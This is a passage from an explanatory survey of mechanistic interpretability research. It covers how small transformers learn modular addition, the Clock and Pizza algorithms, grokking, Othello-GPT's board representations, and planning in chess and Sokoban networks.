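Adding the second frequency increases the correct answer's lead from 0.377 to 1.599. For k = 2, the order around the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. The answers next to 2 are now 5 and 6, while 1 and 3, its neighbors on the first circle, are further away.

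Using several frequencies matters even more when p is 113. With a frequency of 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, and the network would need very large weights to turn that difference of 0.002 into a confident prediction. With a frequency of 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the two frequencies together rule it out.

### Evidence from weights, neurons and ablations

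There are 56 different frequencies for p = 113. The embedding in Nanda and colleagues' main network had sizeable weights for only six of them, and later parts of the network used five, which they call the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The weights from the neurons to the logits matched the third step. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduced these weights with an error below 0.55% of their overall size. The researchers then read the neurons' activations along each direction. For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were

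44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb),

which is almost exactly a multiple of the identity for cos(w(a+b)). A single term of the predicted form explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance along each of the ten directions.

Attention can compute the products in the identity, which a weighted sum cannot, because a head multiplies the information at a position by an attention weight that depends on the numbers. Two of the four heads produced products at a single frequency this way, while the other two mainly amplified the embedding. Most neurons also specialised in one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula with waves and products of waves at that frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the activation.

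The researchers then replaced or removed parts of the network:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' activations | 5.27 |

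Giving every answer the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so the network without the ten directions did worse than guessing. Removing any one key frequency from the logits also increased the loss considerably, but removing any other frequency did not. Many ablation studies lack this baseline. The improvements in the table are less impressive than they seem, because the original loss was already tiny and accuracy could hardly improve.

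Four more networks, trained from different random initial weights, used the same algorithm. Each had three or four key frequencies, which differed from one network to another.

### Progress before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could look for them in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They calculated a restricted loss, keeping only the key frequencies in the logits, to measure how well the circular algorithm would do alone. For the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and measured performance on the training pairs. This loss rises as the network comes to rely less on memorised answers.

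For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the key frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. So the circular algorithm was forming while the network still failed on unseen pairs. Test loss dropped suddenly only later, between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when the network lost most of what it had memorised.

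Nanda and colleagues attribute this sequence to weight decay, the repeated shrinking of all weights that Hinton had used on his family-tree network. Both memorising and adding angles give correct answers on the training pairs, but adding angles needs smaller weights. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar penalty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that Varma and colleagues predicted new effects from the competition between the two solutions and then observed them. One is "ungrokking", in which a network that generalises goes back to memorising when training continues on too few examples.

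The measures use frequencies identified in the finished network, so nobody could have calculated them in this form beforehand. Nanda and colleagues describe a version that tries all 56 frequencies and needs no knowledge of the final ones, but a researcher would still have to know to look for frequencies. They also say they cannot predict when a network will grok.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) suggests that parts of the algorithm can be present even in networks that never generalise. The experiment used networks without attention, in which each neuron's weights form nearly square waves over the numbers. The phase of a wave is its position along the number line, and the phase of a neuron's output wave was the sum of the phases of its two input waves. This relationship largely held even when many training labels were wrong. The researchers extracted the phases from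 networks with 0.40% accuracy and used them to build idealised networks that reached 95.8%. They conclude that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. However, they supplied the clean waves themselves, so the result shows that the phases were present but doesn't show that the original networks could use them.

Grokking, a late jump in test accuracy, is not by itself evidence of a readable algorithm. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it even in linear regression, which has no hidden units that could form a circuit. The evidence for the circular algorithm comes mainly from the weights and ablations.

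### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock and reported that similar networks often learn a different one. Their Pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer by determining which line the average is closest to. The regions around these lines look like pairs of opposite pizza slices.

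The average gives half the required angle. The network can approximately double it without multiplying anything, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Neurons can calculate absolute values easily: ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, which is also how the comparing network computed exclusive-or. The Pizza's score for an answer c is then approximately

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on the difference between the inputs, which is irrelevant to the correct answer but provides a way to tell the algorithms apart. With p = 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 give 2, and the correct answer gets these scores:

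| Sum | Clock, k = 1 | Pizza, k = 1 | Pizza, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 4 | 1 | 0.901 | 0.623 |
| 6 + 3 | 1 | 0.223 | 0.901 |

On the first circle, 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other, so their average is close to the centre and the score is weak. They are closer together on the second circle. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that a pair with a weak score on one can have a stronger score on another.

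Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed attention weights, so that its attention could not multiply. They measured how much the correct answer's logit depended on the difference a − b. Their "distance irrelevance" is the typical spread of this logit among input pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread over all pairs. It is near 0 when the difference determines the logit and near 1 when the difference hardly matters. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

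They also measured whether a small change to the representation of a affects a logit in the same way as an identical change to the representation of b. The effects should match in the Pizza algorithm, which uses only the average of the two representations, but generally not in the Clock algorithm, which multiplies them. The similarity was 99.37% with fixed attention and 33.36% with ordinary attention.

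To test the Pizza formula, "The Clock and the Pizza" reduced the fixed-attention network's embedding to one circle at a time. This formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The fixed-attention network was 32.8% accurate with one circle and 91.4% accurate with three, while the ordinary network was 100% accurate with three.

When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the attention weights from fixed to learned, networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched later. But many networks fitted neither description. Only 34.31% of the successful one-layer networks represented the numbers on circles, and the share was about 6% to 12% in networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work. Researchers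 understand a few networks for modular addition unusually well, but most of the networks in this experiment had no explanation.

### Whether the Clock exists

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm. They looked at the values that enter the neurons before ReLU. For a neuron in the first MLP layer, this value is close to

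cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where the phases φ and ψ determine which values of a and b affect the neuron most strongly. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, then all neurons with the same frequency depend on only two quantities, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's average, and the pairs of inputs fill a disc. If the phases are independent, four quantities remain and the pairs form a torus, the surface of a ring.

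In hundreds of trained networks, the phases were almost equal whether attention was fixed or learned. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded a Pizza and a Clock that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance in the neurons for the frequency they examined, and the points formed a disc. The Clock's neurons were most active when a and b were close together, which was supposed to be typical of the Pizza. A torus appeared only in networks whose design kept the representations of a and b separate instead of adding them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

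Their analysis makes a strong case that the two kinds of network share a representation early on, but it is harder to reconcile with some measurements of the output. For Nanda and colleagues' main network, the Clock formula with fitted amplitudes explained 95% of the variance in the logits. If those logits had followed the Pizza formula exactly, the Clock formula could have explained only about 81%. (The factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| averages 2/π and its square averages 1/2, so the share is (2/π)² ÷ 1/2 = 8/π².) That network therefore cannot have been a pure Pizza, although this calculation does not show whether its neurons received a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also used different training conditions, with p = 59, 1,024 neurons, 90% of the pairs and much weaker weight decay.

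Others still use the original account despite this question. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes Nanda and colleagues' transformer as a well-understood Clock and extends it to several artificial languages, each with its own tokens for the numbers.

### The dispute over permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The permutations, or reorderings, of five objects form another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn one algorithm for all finite groups. Mathematicians can represent each element of a group by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their elements. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. The comparison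 uses the trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2·cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the Clock's score.

Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with an identical setup and found neither the matrices nor their multiplication in the weights, except for a one-dimensional representation that records whether a permutation is odd or even. They instead explained the networks with cosets, such as the set of all permutations that move the first object to third place. If one permutation moves the first object to third place and the next moves whatever is third to fifth place, then together they move the first object to fifth place. A network can identify the answer by combining enough partial facts like this.

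Chughtai and colleagues had good reasons for their account, and Stander and colleagues also found that weights and activations were concentrated on particular matrix representations when expressed in the appropriate mathematical basis. However, Stander and colleagues proved that functions based on cosets produce the same concentration, and that the number of cosets two elements share correlates with the trace. Much of the original evidence therefore fit both accounts, but looking for the multiplication itself distinguished them.

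A poor choice of basis can also hide an algorithm. An earlier study of modular multiplication reported that networks use all frequencies, with no clear structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, and interpreted the trained transformer's weights in this order as a Clock. For example, with p = 7, if we ignore multiples of 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, such as 3⁵ for 5 and 3⁴ for 4. To calculate 5 × 4, we add the exponents to get 9, which we can replace with 3 because the powers repeat every six steps. The answer is 3³ = 27, which is 6 after subtracting 21.

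### One algorithm at a higher level

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) extended the idea of cosets to the Clock, the Pizza and networks without attention. They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets a number be identified by its remainders. For instance, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5.

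The theorem doesn't help with a prime such as 59, which has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues therefore replace exact remainders with what they call approximate cosets, groups of numbers that are close together on a circle. In the example with p = 7, the three numbers closest to the answer are 1, 2 and 3 on the first circle and 5, 2 and 6 on the second, so the only number in both groups is the answer, 2.

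Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed for the correct answer to score well above the others grows with the logarithm of p. Networks with learned embeddings, including both Clocks and Pizzas, followed this pattern over a wide range of moduli. When p was 66, which is not prime, networks tended to learn frequencies that correspond to exact cosets, as expected if the comparison with the theorem is apt. Across many settings, the researchers could replace first-layer neurons with fitted waves without reducing accuracy.

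This is consistent with the finding that networks compute their answers in different ways. McCracken and colleagues compare the abstract algorithm to a search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. By that standard, Clocks and Pizzas are two implementations, and whether to call them one algorithm depends on how much detail an explanation should include. The abstract version makes fewer predictions about any single network. For example, it does not predict whether 6 + 3 will get a weaker score than 5 + 4. McCracken and colleagues also only conjecture that all groups fit this pattern, based on modular addition and the work on permutations.

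### Extracting the structure without assuming it

Nanda and colleagues first had to guess that waves were involved. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) tried to recover the algorithm automatically. His method finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most and to which the output is most sensitive, which together form what he calls a core. He then checks that the network still works with only the core, and that its performance falls to near chance when he removes the core.

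Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers on addition with p = 53. All three grokked after about 800 passes through the data, and small cores that passed both checks appeared at the same time. To see what a core computes, he fitted a matrix that predicts how its activations change when an input increases by 1. If the change is a rotation, the matrix's eigenvalues lie on a circle of radius 1, and their positions give the angles of rotation. The eigenvalues were scattered inside the circle before grokking, then moved onto it at grokking in every run. The angles differed between runs, as did the frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found.

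Adding 1 fifty-three times returns every number to where it started, so any matrix that reproduces this step exactly must have its eigenvalues on the circle. The informative result is that one matrix can describe the step for all numbers in so few dimensions. The method didn't assume waves, but Schiffman chose to study "add 1" and to describe it with a matrix, and both choices suit a cyclic task.

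With further training under weight decay, the cores unexpectedly grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions over 20,000 passes, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. Without weight decay after grokking, the cores stayed small. Schiffman explains that weight decay penalises the squares of the weights, so spreading a computation across more frequencies reduces the penalty. For example, ten frequencies with amplitudes of 0.1 can give the correct answer about the same lead over the other answers as one frequency with an amplitude of 1, but their squares add up to 0.1 instead of 1.

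The same reasoning predicts that networks grok sooner when p is larger, because more frequencies are available. Twelve runs at each setting confirmed this, and networks with p = 17 or less did not grok within 50,000 steps.

Other researchers describe weight decay as having almost the opposite effect. Nanda and colleagues found that their network became concentrated on fewer frequencies as it grokked, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes weight decay as pruning unneeded frequencies in two-layer networks. The networks and the lengths of training differ, so both effects may be real, but it is not yet clear what determines which one dominates. Researchers also do not yet know why training finds waves at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not discover waves just because they can solve the task, and that earlier theory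 assumed they were relevant. It tries to derive them from statistics of the training data.

### Proofs and programs

An explanation can fit the measurements and still leave out something important. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues introduced a stricter test, which is to use the explanation to prove that a network achieves at least a certain accuracy. They applied it to one-layer transformers without MLP layers, trained to output the largest of K numbers.

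The simplest way to prove a network's exact accuracy is to run it on every possible input, but for four numbers below 64 this takes 16,777,216 runs. A correct explanation can shorten the proof by showing that many inputs need not be checked separately. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes doing this with a program that takes the weights and the explanation and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A wrong or vague explanation will make the guarantee weak or the calculation long, but it cannot make the guarantee false, because the program still works from the real weights.

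Gross and colleagues found that better understanding led to shorter proofs, and that the strength of the guarantee could be used to grade an explanation. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure. For example, the correct answer might lead by 1.6 while an explanation leaves out ten effects of up to 0.2 each. These effects will rarely all favour the same wrong answer, but a proof has to allow for a total of 2, so it cannot guarantee that the correct answer wins. Explanations of larger networks leave out many more such effects. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour, which would make the test more practical but less strict.

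A different test is to turn the network into a program, which Michaud, Liao and colleagues did automatically for small recurrent networks in *Opening the AI black box* (2024). Their method searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights without changing its behaviour. Next, it looks for clusters in the hidden activations that can stand for bits or whole numbers. Finally, it searches for short formulas that connect them and writes these as Python code.

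In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 hidden activations formed four clusters. Michaud and colleagues interpret these as the four combinations of two bits, the current digit of the answer and the digit to carry. This is the method children learn at school, although the network was trained only on inputs and answers.

The method produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when given examples of the inputs and outputs, but failed on 13 of the 32 that the method solved. The researchers had discarded tasks that their networks did not learn perfectly, so the method's 30 failures were all on networks that worked. The networks were very small, and the search for the smallest possible network favours simple solutions, so the result does not indicate how often the method would succeed on networks of ordinary size.

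### From small networks to language models

Nanda and colleagues' analysis took a great deal of manual work on a network with one task, and their progress measures apply only to that task. Schiffman's automatic method has gone furthest beyond this setting, to six language models ranging from GPT-2 small, with 124 million weights, to a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. In each, a single direction in the activations largely controlled whether the model predicted a singular or a plural verb. Removing it made agreement worse, and reversing it made the models predict the wrong form. For the task with Mary and John, he found larger cores at two places in each model. These results show that the method can locate information that language models use, but a direction for singular and plural is much simpler than an algorithm.

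A language model also uses the circular representation of numbers, but in a different procedure. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B handles hours, days and months. To find the month five months after October, Llama first adds 10 and 5 to get 15, using a general wave-based mechanism for decimal addition, and then converts 15 to March. A network like Nanda and colleagues' would add 10 and 5 directly on a circle of twelve.

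## Board positions and planning inside game-playing networks, 2022–2026

In a board game, the legal moves depend on earlier moves. A network trained only on lists of moves might therefore keep track of the board, or it might rely on statistical patterns in the lists. Researchers use "world model" to mean an internal record of the state behind the data and the rules by which that state changes. Most of the evidence about board games comes from Othello.

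Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, starting with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so knowing who placed a disc is not enough to know whose it is now.

### Reading the board from the activations

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, only to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as "C4", and nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers then removed every game beginning with C5, one of the four possible openings, from the training data.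 The error rate rose only to 0.02%, so the network can't simply have memorised games.

They also trained a network on about 112,000 championship games, and it made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. For both networks, they trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. These are the lowest error rates across the layers:

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
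|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| With a hidden layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Probes do better than this even on an untrained network, as they did on the untrained copy of BERT. But giving the probe a hidden layer hardly helped on the untrained network, so the probe was not working out the board by itself, which is the problem that control tasks for grammar probes were meant to detect.

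Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe is enough if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. This probe reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for a linear probe trained on black and white.

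The difference arises because a disc's colour is an exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is about to move, or if it is "yours" and White is about to move. If the network represents "mine" and "Black to move" along separate directions, no weighted sum of the two can give the colour. A linear probe can still find the empty squares. If about 53% of squares are empty and the probe guesses the colour of the rest, its accuracy is 0.53 + 0.47/2, or about 76%, which is close to what the linear probes for black and white achieved.

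The new probe was compared with a weak baseline, the same probe on an untrained network, which reached at most 37%. Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game gives 61.8%. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, made a better comparison by training a predictor on who had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, without calculating which discs had changed colour. It was right about 80% of the time for black and white and 81% for mine and yours. His linear probe for black and white reached only 74%, so it is no evidence that the network tracks colour changes. His linear probe for mine and yours reached 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the predictor and a perfect score.

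In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report that the models learned very similar board features, so these features don't seem to depend on one model design.

### Editing the board

To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board it represents, Li and colleagues edited its activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from a white disc to a black one. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

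If the edited board has N legal moves, the score counts how many of the network's N most probable moves are illegal and how many legal moves are missing from them. With ten legal moves, a list containing nine of them and one illegal move has two errors. Nanda and colleagues used the same score but a much simpler edit, adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream. Each test used 1,000 cases:

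| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards that can occur | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, boards that cannot occur | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, emptying a square | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Both lists have the same length, so every illegal move included means a legal one is left out, and errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at least 94% of the cases had none. Random damage would be unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of a particular different board. The results on impossible boards are especially strong evidence because the network could not have seen those boards in training.

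Both methods required edits to several layers. After Li and colleagues changed a square in one layer, the next layer partly restored the square's original state, presumably from information about the earlier moves. So the network uses its representation of the board, but it doesn't store the board in one place and discard the moves.

### Many local rules

Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't follow a whole game as a person would, by updating the board after each of up to 60 moves. A layer can't use the board it computed at the previous move, because a transformer passes information between positions only from one layer to the next. The model must therefore work out much of the current board in parallel.

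The network can work out which squares are occupied just by collecting the moves so far, because a used square never becomes empty again. Nanda and colleagues found that the first layer's attention heads do this. A probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy immediately after these heads, compared with 76.8% before them. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the network's coding of occupied squares as "mine" and "yours".

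In the interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) investigated how the network determines who owns each disc. One rule they found in the first two layers is that if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule makes mistakes when B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, and later layers correct them. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network combines many such rules, each tied to a small part of the board.

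The same seems true of choosing legal moves. A move is legal if it completes one of 1,036 patterns of discs. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each detect a small group of these patterns almost perfectly. All the patterns in a group make the same move legal. Neurons in three layers covered 75.2% of the patterns. Ablating a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5%, while the probability of other moves changed by only 0.03%. In the last layer, ablation raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons make legal moves less likely. Lin and colleagues think these neurons may help to spread the probability evenly over all legal moves, as random games require.

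The researchers' best guess was that the network has only a collection of independent rules, although they could not rule out that it also has a short algorithm. One reader objected that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would look much the same if it made all its checks at once. The important question is then whether a short description could generate all the rules, which a list of 610 neurons doesn't answer.

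The network also doesn't always need the complete board to predict legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete correct board. Near the end, most squares are occupied and a larger share of the empty ones are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Edits to the network's internal board still worked in the second half of the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. Nanda and colleagues therefore suspect that several circuits contribute to the same predictions.

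In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves. This probability stays low early in the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58. The measure is stricter than checking only whether the top prediction is legal, which Garg found it was in 99.94% of positions. Rules that sometimes misfire could explain the increase, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

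### Does the same position always mean the same thing?

Predicting legal moves can be easy even without tracking the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that ignores the board and always picks a column at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

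Vafa and colleagues therefore proposed two tests based on longer continuations. A model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses two histories that lead to different states, so the model should accept some continuations after only one of them. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

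Researchers trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. The models received a starting point and a destination, followed by turns such as "north" and "east". Some models learned from the shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest when the map's distances were slightly altered, and some from random routes.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
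|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first model found the shortest route in 97% of new journeys, yet it rarely treated two routes to the same place alike. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of its turns with random legal ones, only 8% of its routes remained valid. The model trained on random routes still produced valid routes 100% of the time, after rounding, and 74% of the time even when they replaced three quarters of its turns. It therefore coped with most detours despite its poor compression score.

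Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw a street map from the routes that this last model generated. The map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over others. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. So the model's mistakes were not just random deviations from an otherwise accurate internal map.

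The Othello network trained on championship games failed both tests, and its play broke down as soon as the researchers introduced unexpected moves. The network trained on random games did well on both tests and kept playing almost perfectly. The editing experiments above used the random-games network, so Vafa and colleagues' results do not refute the claim that it tracks the board. But probes also worked fairly well on the championship network, so being able to read a board from a network's activations is not enough to show that the network tracks it.

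### How a network can use a board without a coherent world model

A probe's accuracy is an average over squares and positions. With 99.6% accuracy on each square and independent errors, about 23% of boards would still have at least one square wrong. More importantly, the network can use the board and something else as well. Suppose the logit for a move is

f(board) + g(history),

where g depends on the order of the earlier moves. Editing the board changes f and therefore the predicted moves, exactly as the experiments found. But two histories that lead to the same board can still produce different predictions because g differs. In a coherent world model, g would have no effect on which moves the network accepts.

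The compression test's results depend on the size of g. If a continuation has a probability of 1.2% after one history and 0.8% after another, the test counts this as a failure, even though the difference is small. Vafa and colleagues also tried other thresholds, and the impossible streets suggest that small differences don't fully explain the failures. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test that avoids these thresholds.

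A network can also predict correctly without representing the explanation a scientist would give. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) studied a model trained on planetary orbits. They reasoned that how a model extrapolates from a few examples of a new task reveals which regularities it relies on. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should readily extrapolate to the forces on a planet, but this one predicted them poorly. Accurate predictions of a planet's next position can't show that a model has found Newton's law, because Kepler's ellipses describe the planet's path without using forces.

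"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" (2025) reports that Othello models, when fine-tuned on new tasks, tended to group positions by their legal next moves. Different boards can have the same legal moves, so this grouping does not distinguish every board. The models may still have information about individual squares that has little influence on how they learn a new task.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng cited Othello-GPT as support for the view that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) replies that the experiments support only a narrower claim, that the network uses a board representation within this game. Calling that representation a world model doesn't show that the network has the other abilities people associate with understanding, such as forming a new representation when the old one doesn't apply.

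### Looking ahead in chess

Unlike tracking a board, which requires information about past moves, planning requires information about possible future moves. Chess programs usually get this information by searching through possible continuations. Leela Chess Zero also has a neural network that can suggest a move without searching.

Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether the chess network Leela internally represents future moves when choosing its current one. They selected puzzles that Leela solved, that had one clearly best sequence of moves, and that would be hard to solve without looking ahead. Activation patching showed that activations on the squares where later moves in the solution would land had unusually large effects on Leela's choice of current move. Ablating attention heads provided further causal evidence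 of look-ahead.

A probe alone would have been less convincing, because it might predict the best later move from features of the current position, such as an exposed king. Patching gives stronger evidence, but the puzzles were selected, so the experiment doesn't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also did not reconstruct the algorithm or test whether Leela compares several possible sequences, as a search would.

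Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis and found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found evidence that it considers more than one sequence of moves, although its behaviour varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets", and attributes this to learned preferences that override look-ahead when the network chooses a move.

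Jenner and colleagues caution that chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do. Evidence that language models plan, for example by choosing a rhyme before writing the line, therefore has to come from experiments on those models.

### Plans for pushing boxes

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked goals. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, which rewards successful play without giving the agent a planning procedure or a model of what its actions will do.

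Bush and colleagues used probes to look for concepts that a planner would need, then watched plans form in the agent's activations. The process resembled a search that starts from the boxes and the goals at the same time. When they altered the plans, the agent's behaviour changed. During training, the plans appeared at the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation before acting. This would be expected if the agent used the extra time to improve a plan, though the timing alone would be only correlational evidence.

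In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced planning to particular weights in a convolutional recurrent network that plays Sokoban. The network stores its future moves in path channels, which are sets of activations laid out like the maze. Small groups of weights, called kernels, pass activation from one square to the next. These weights match the change in position that each action would cause, so they contain part of a model of the game, which the network was not explicitly trained to learn.

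In a simplified example, a box is on square 1 of a straight corridor and its goal is square 5, so the plan needs a push to the right from each of squares 1 to 4. An activation of 1 means the plan includes a push from that square.

| Stage | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After one update | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The activation on square 1 comes from the box, and the one on square 4 comes from the goal. One kernel extends the plan forwards from square 1 to square 2, and another extends it backwards from square 4 to square 3. With only the forward kernel, filling the gap would take two updates.

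If the path runs into an obstacle, the network puts a negative value there. The same kernels pass this value back along the path and cancel its last few steps, which lets another path take over. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a form of backtracking.

The architecture provides some of this mechanism. Because the network is convolutional and recurrent, it did not have to learn to use the same kernel everywhere in the maze or to apply it repeatedly. Training determined the content of the kernels, including the direction in which each one extends a path. Taufeeque and colleagues call their reconstruction partial, but it explains more than the work on Leela does, because it connects the plans to the weights that build and revise them.

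## Superposition and the search for better units than neurons, 2022–2026

The studies of curves, names and Sokoban plans started from parts built into the network's design, such as neurons, attention heads and channels. Single neurons in the MLP layers of language models are rarely as convenient to start from. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

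To see how common this was, a member of the team rated neurons and some proposed alternatives without knowing which was which. He looked at examples from the whole range of each unit's activation, as the team that studied curve detectors had done. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The same year, OpenAI automated the process on GPT-2 XL. One language model wrote an explanation of each neuron and then used it to predict the neuron's activations. About 1.7% of the neurons had explanations that predicted their activations well. Both audits measure whether a particular rater succeeded, so some of the other neurons may have explanations that nobody found.

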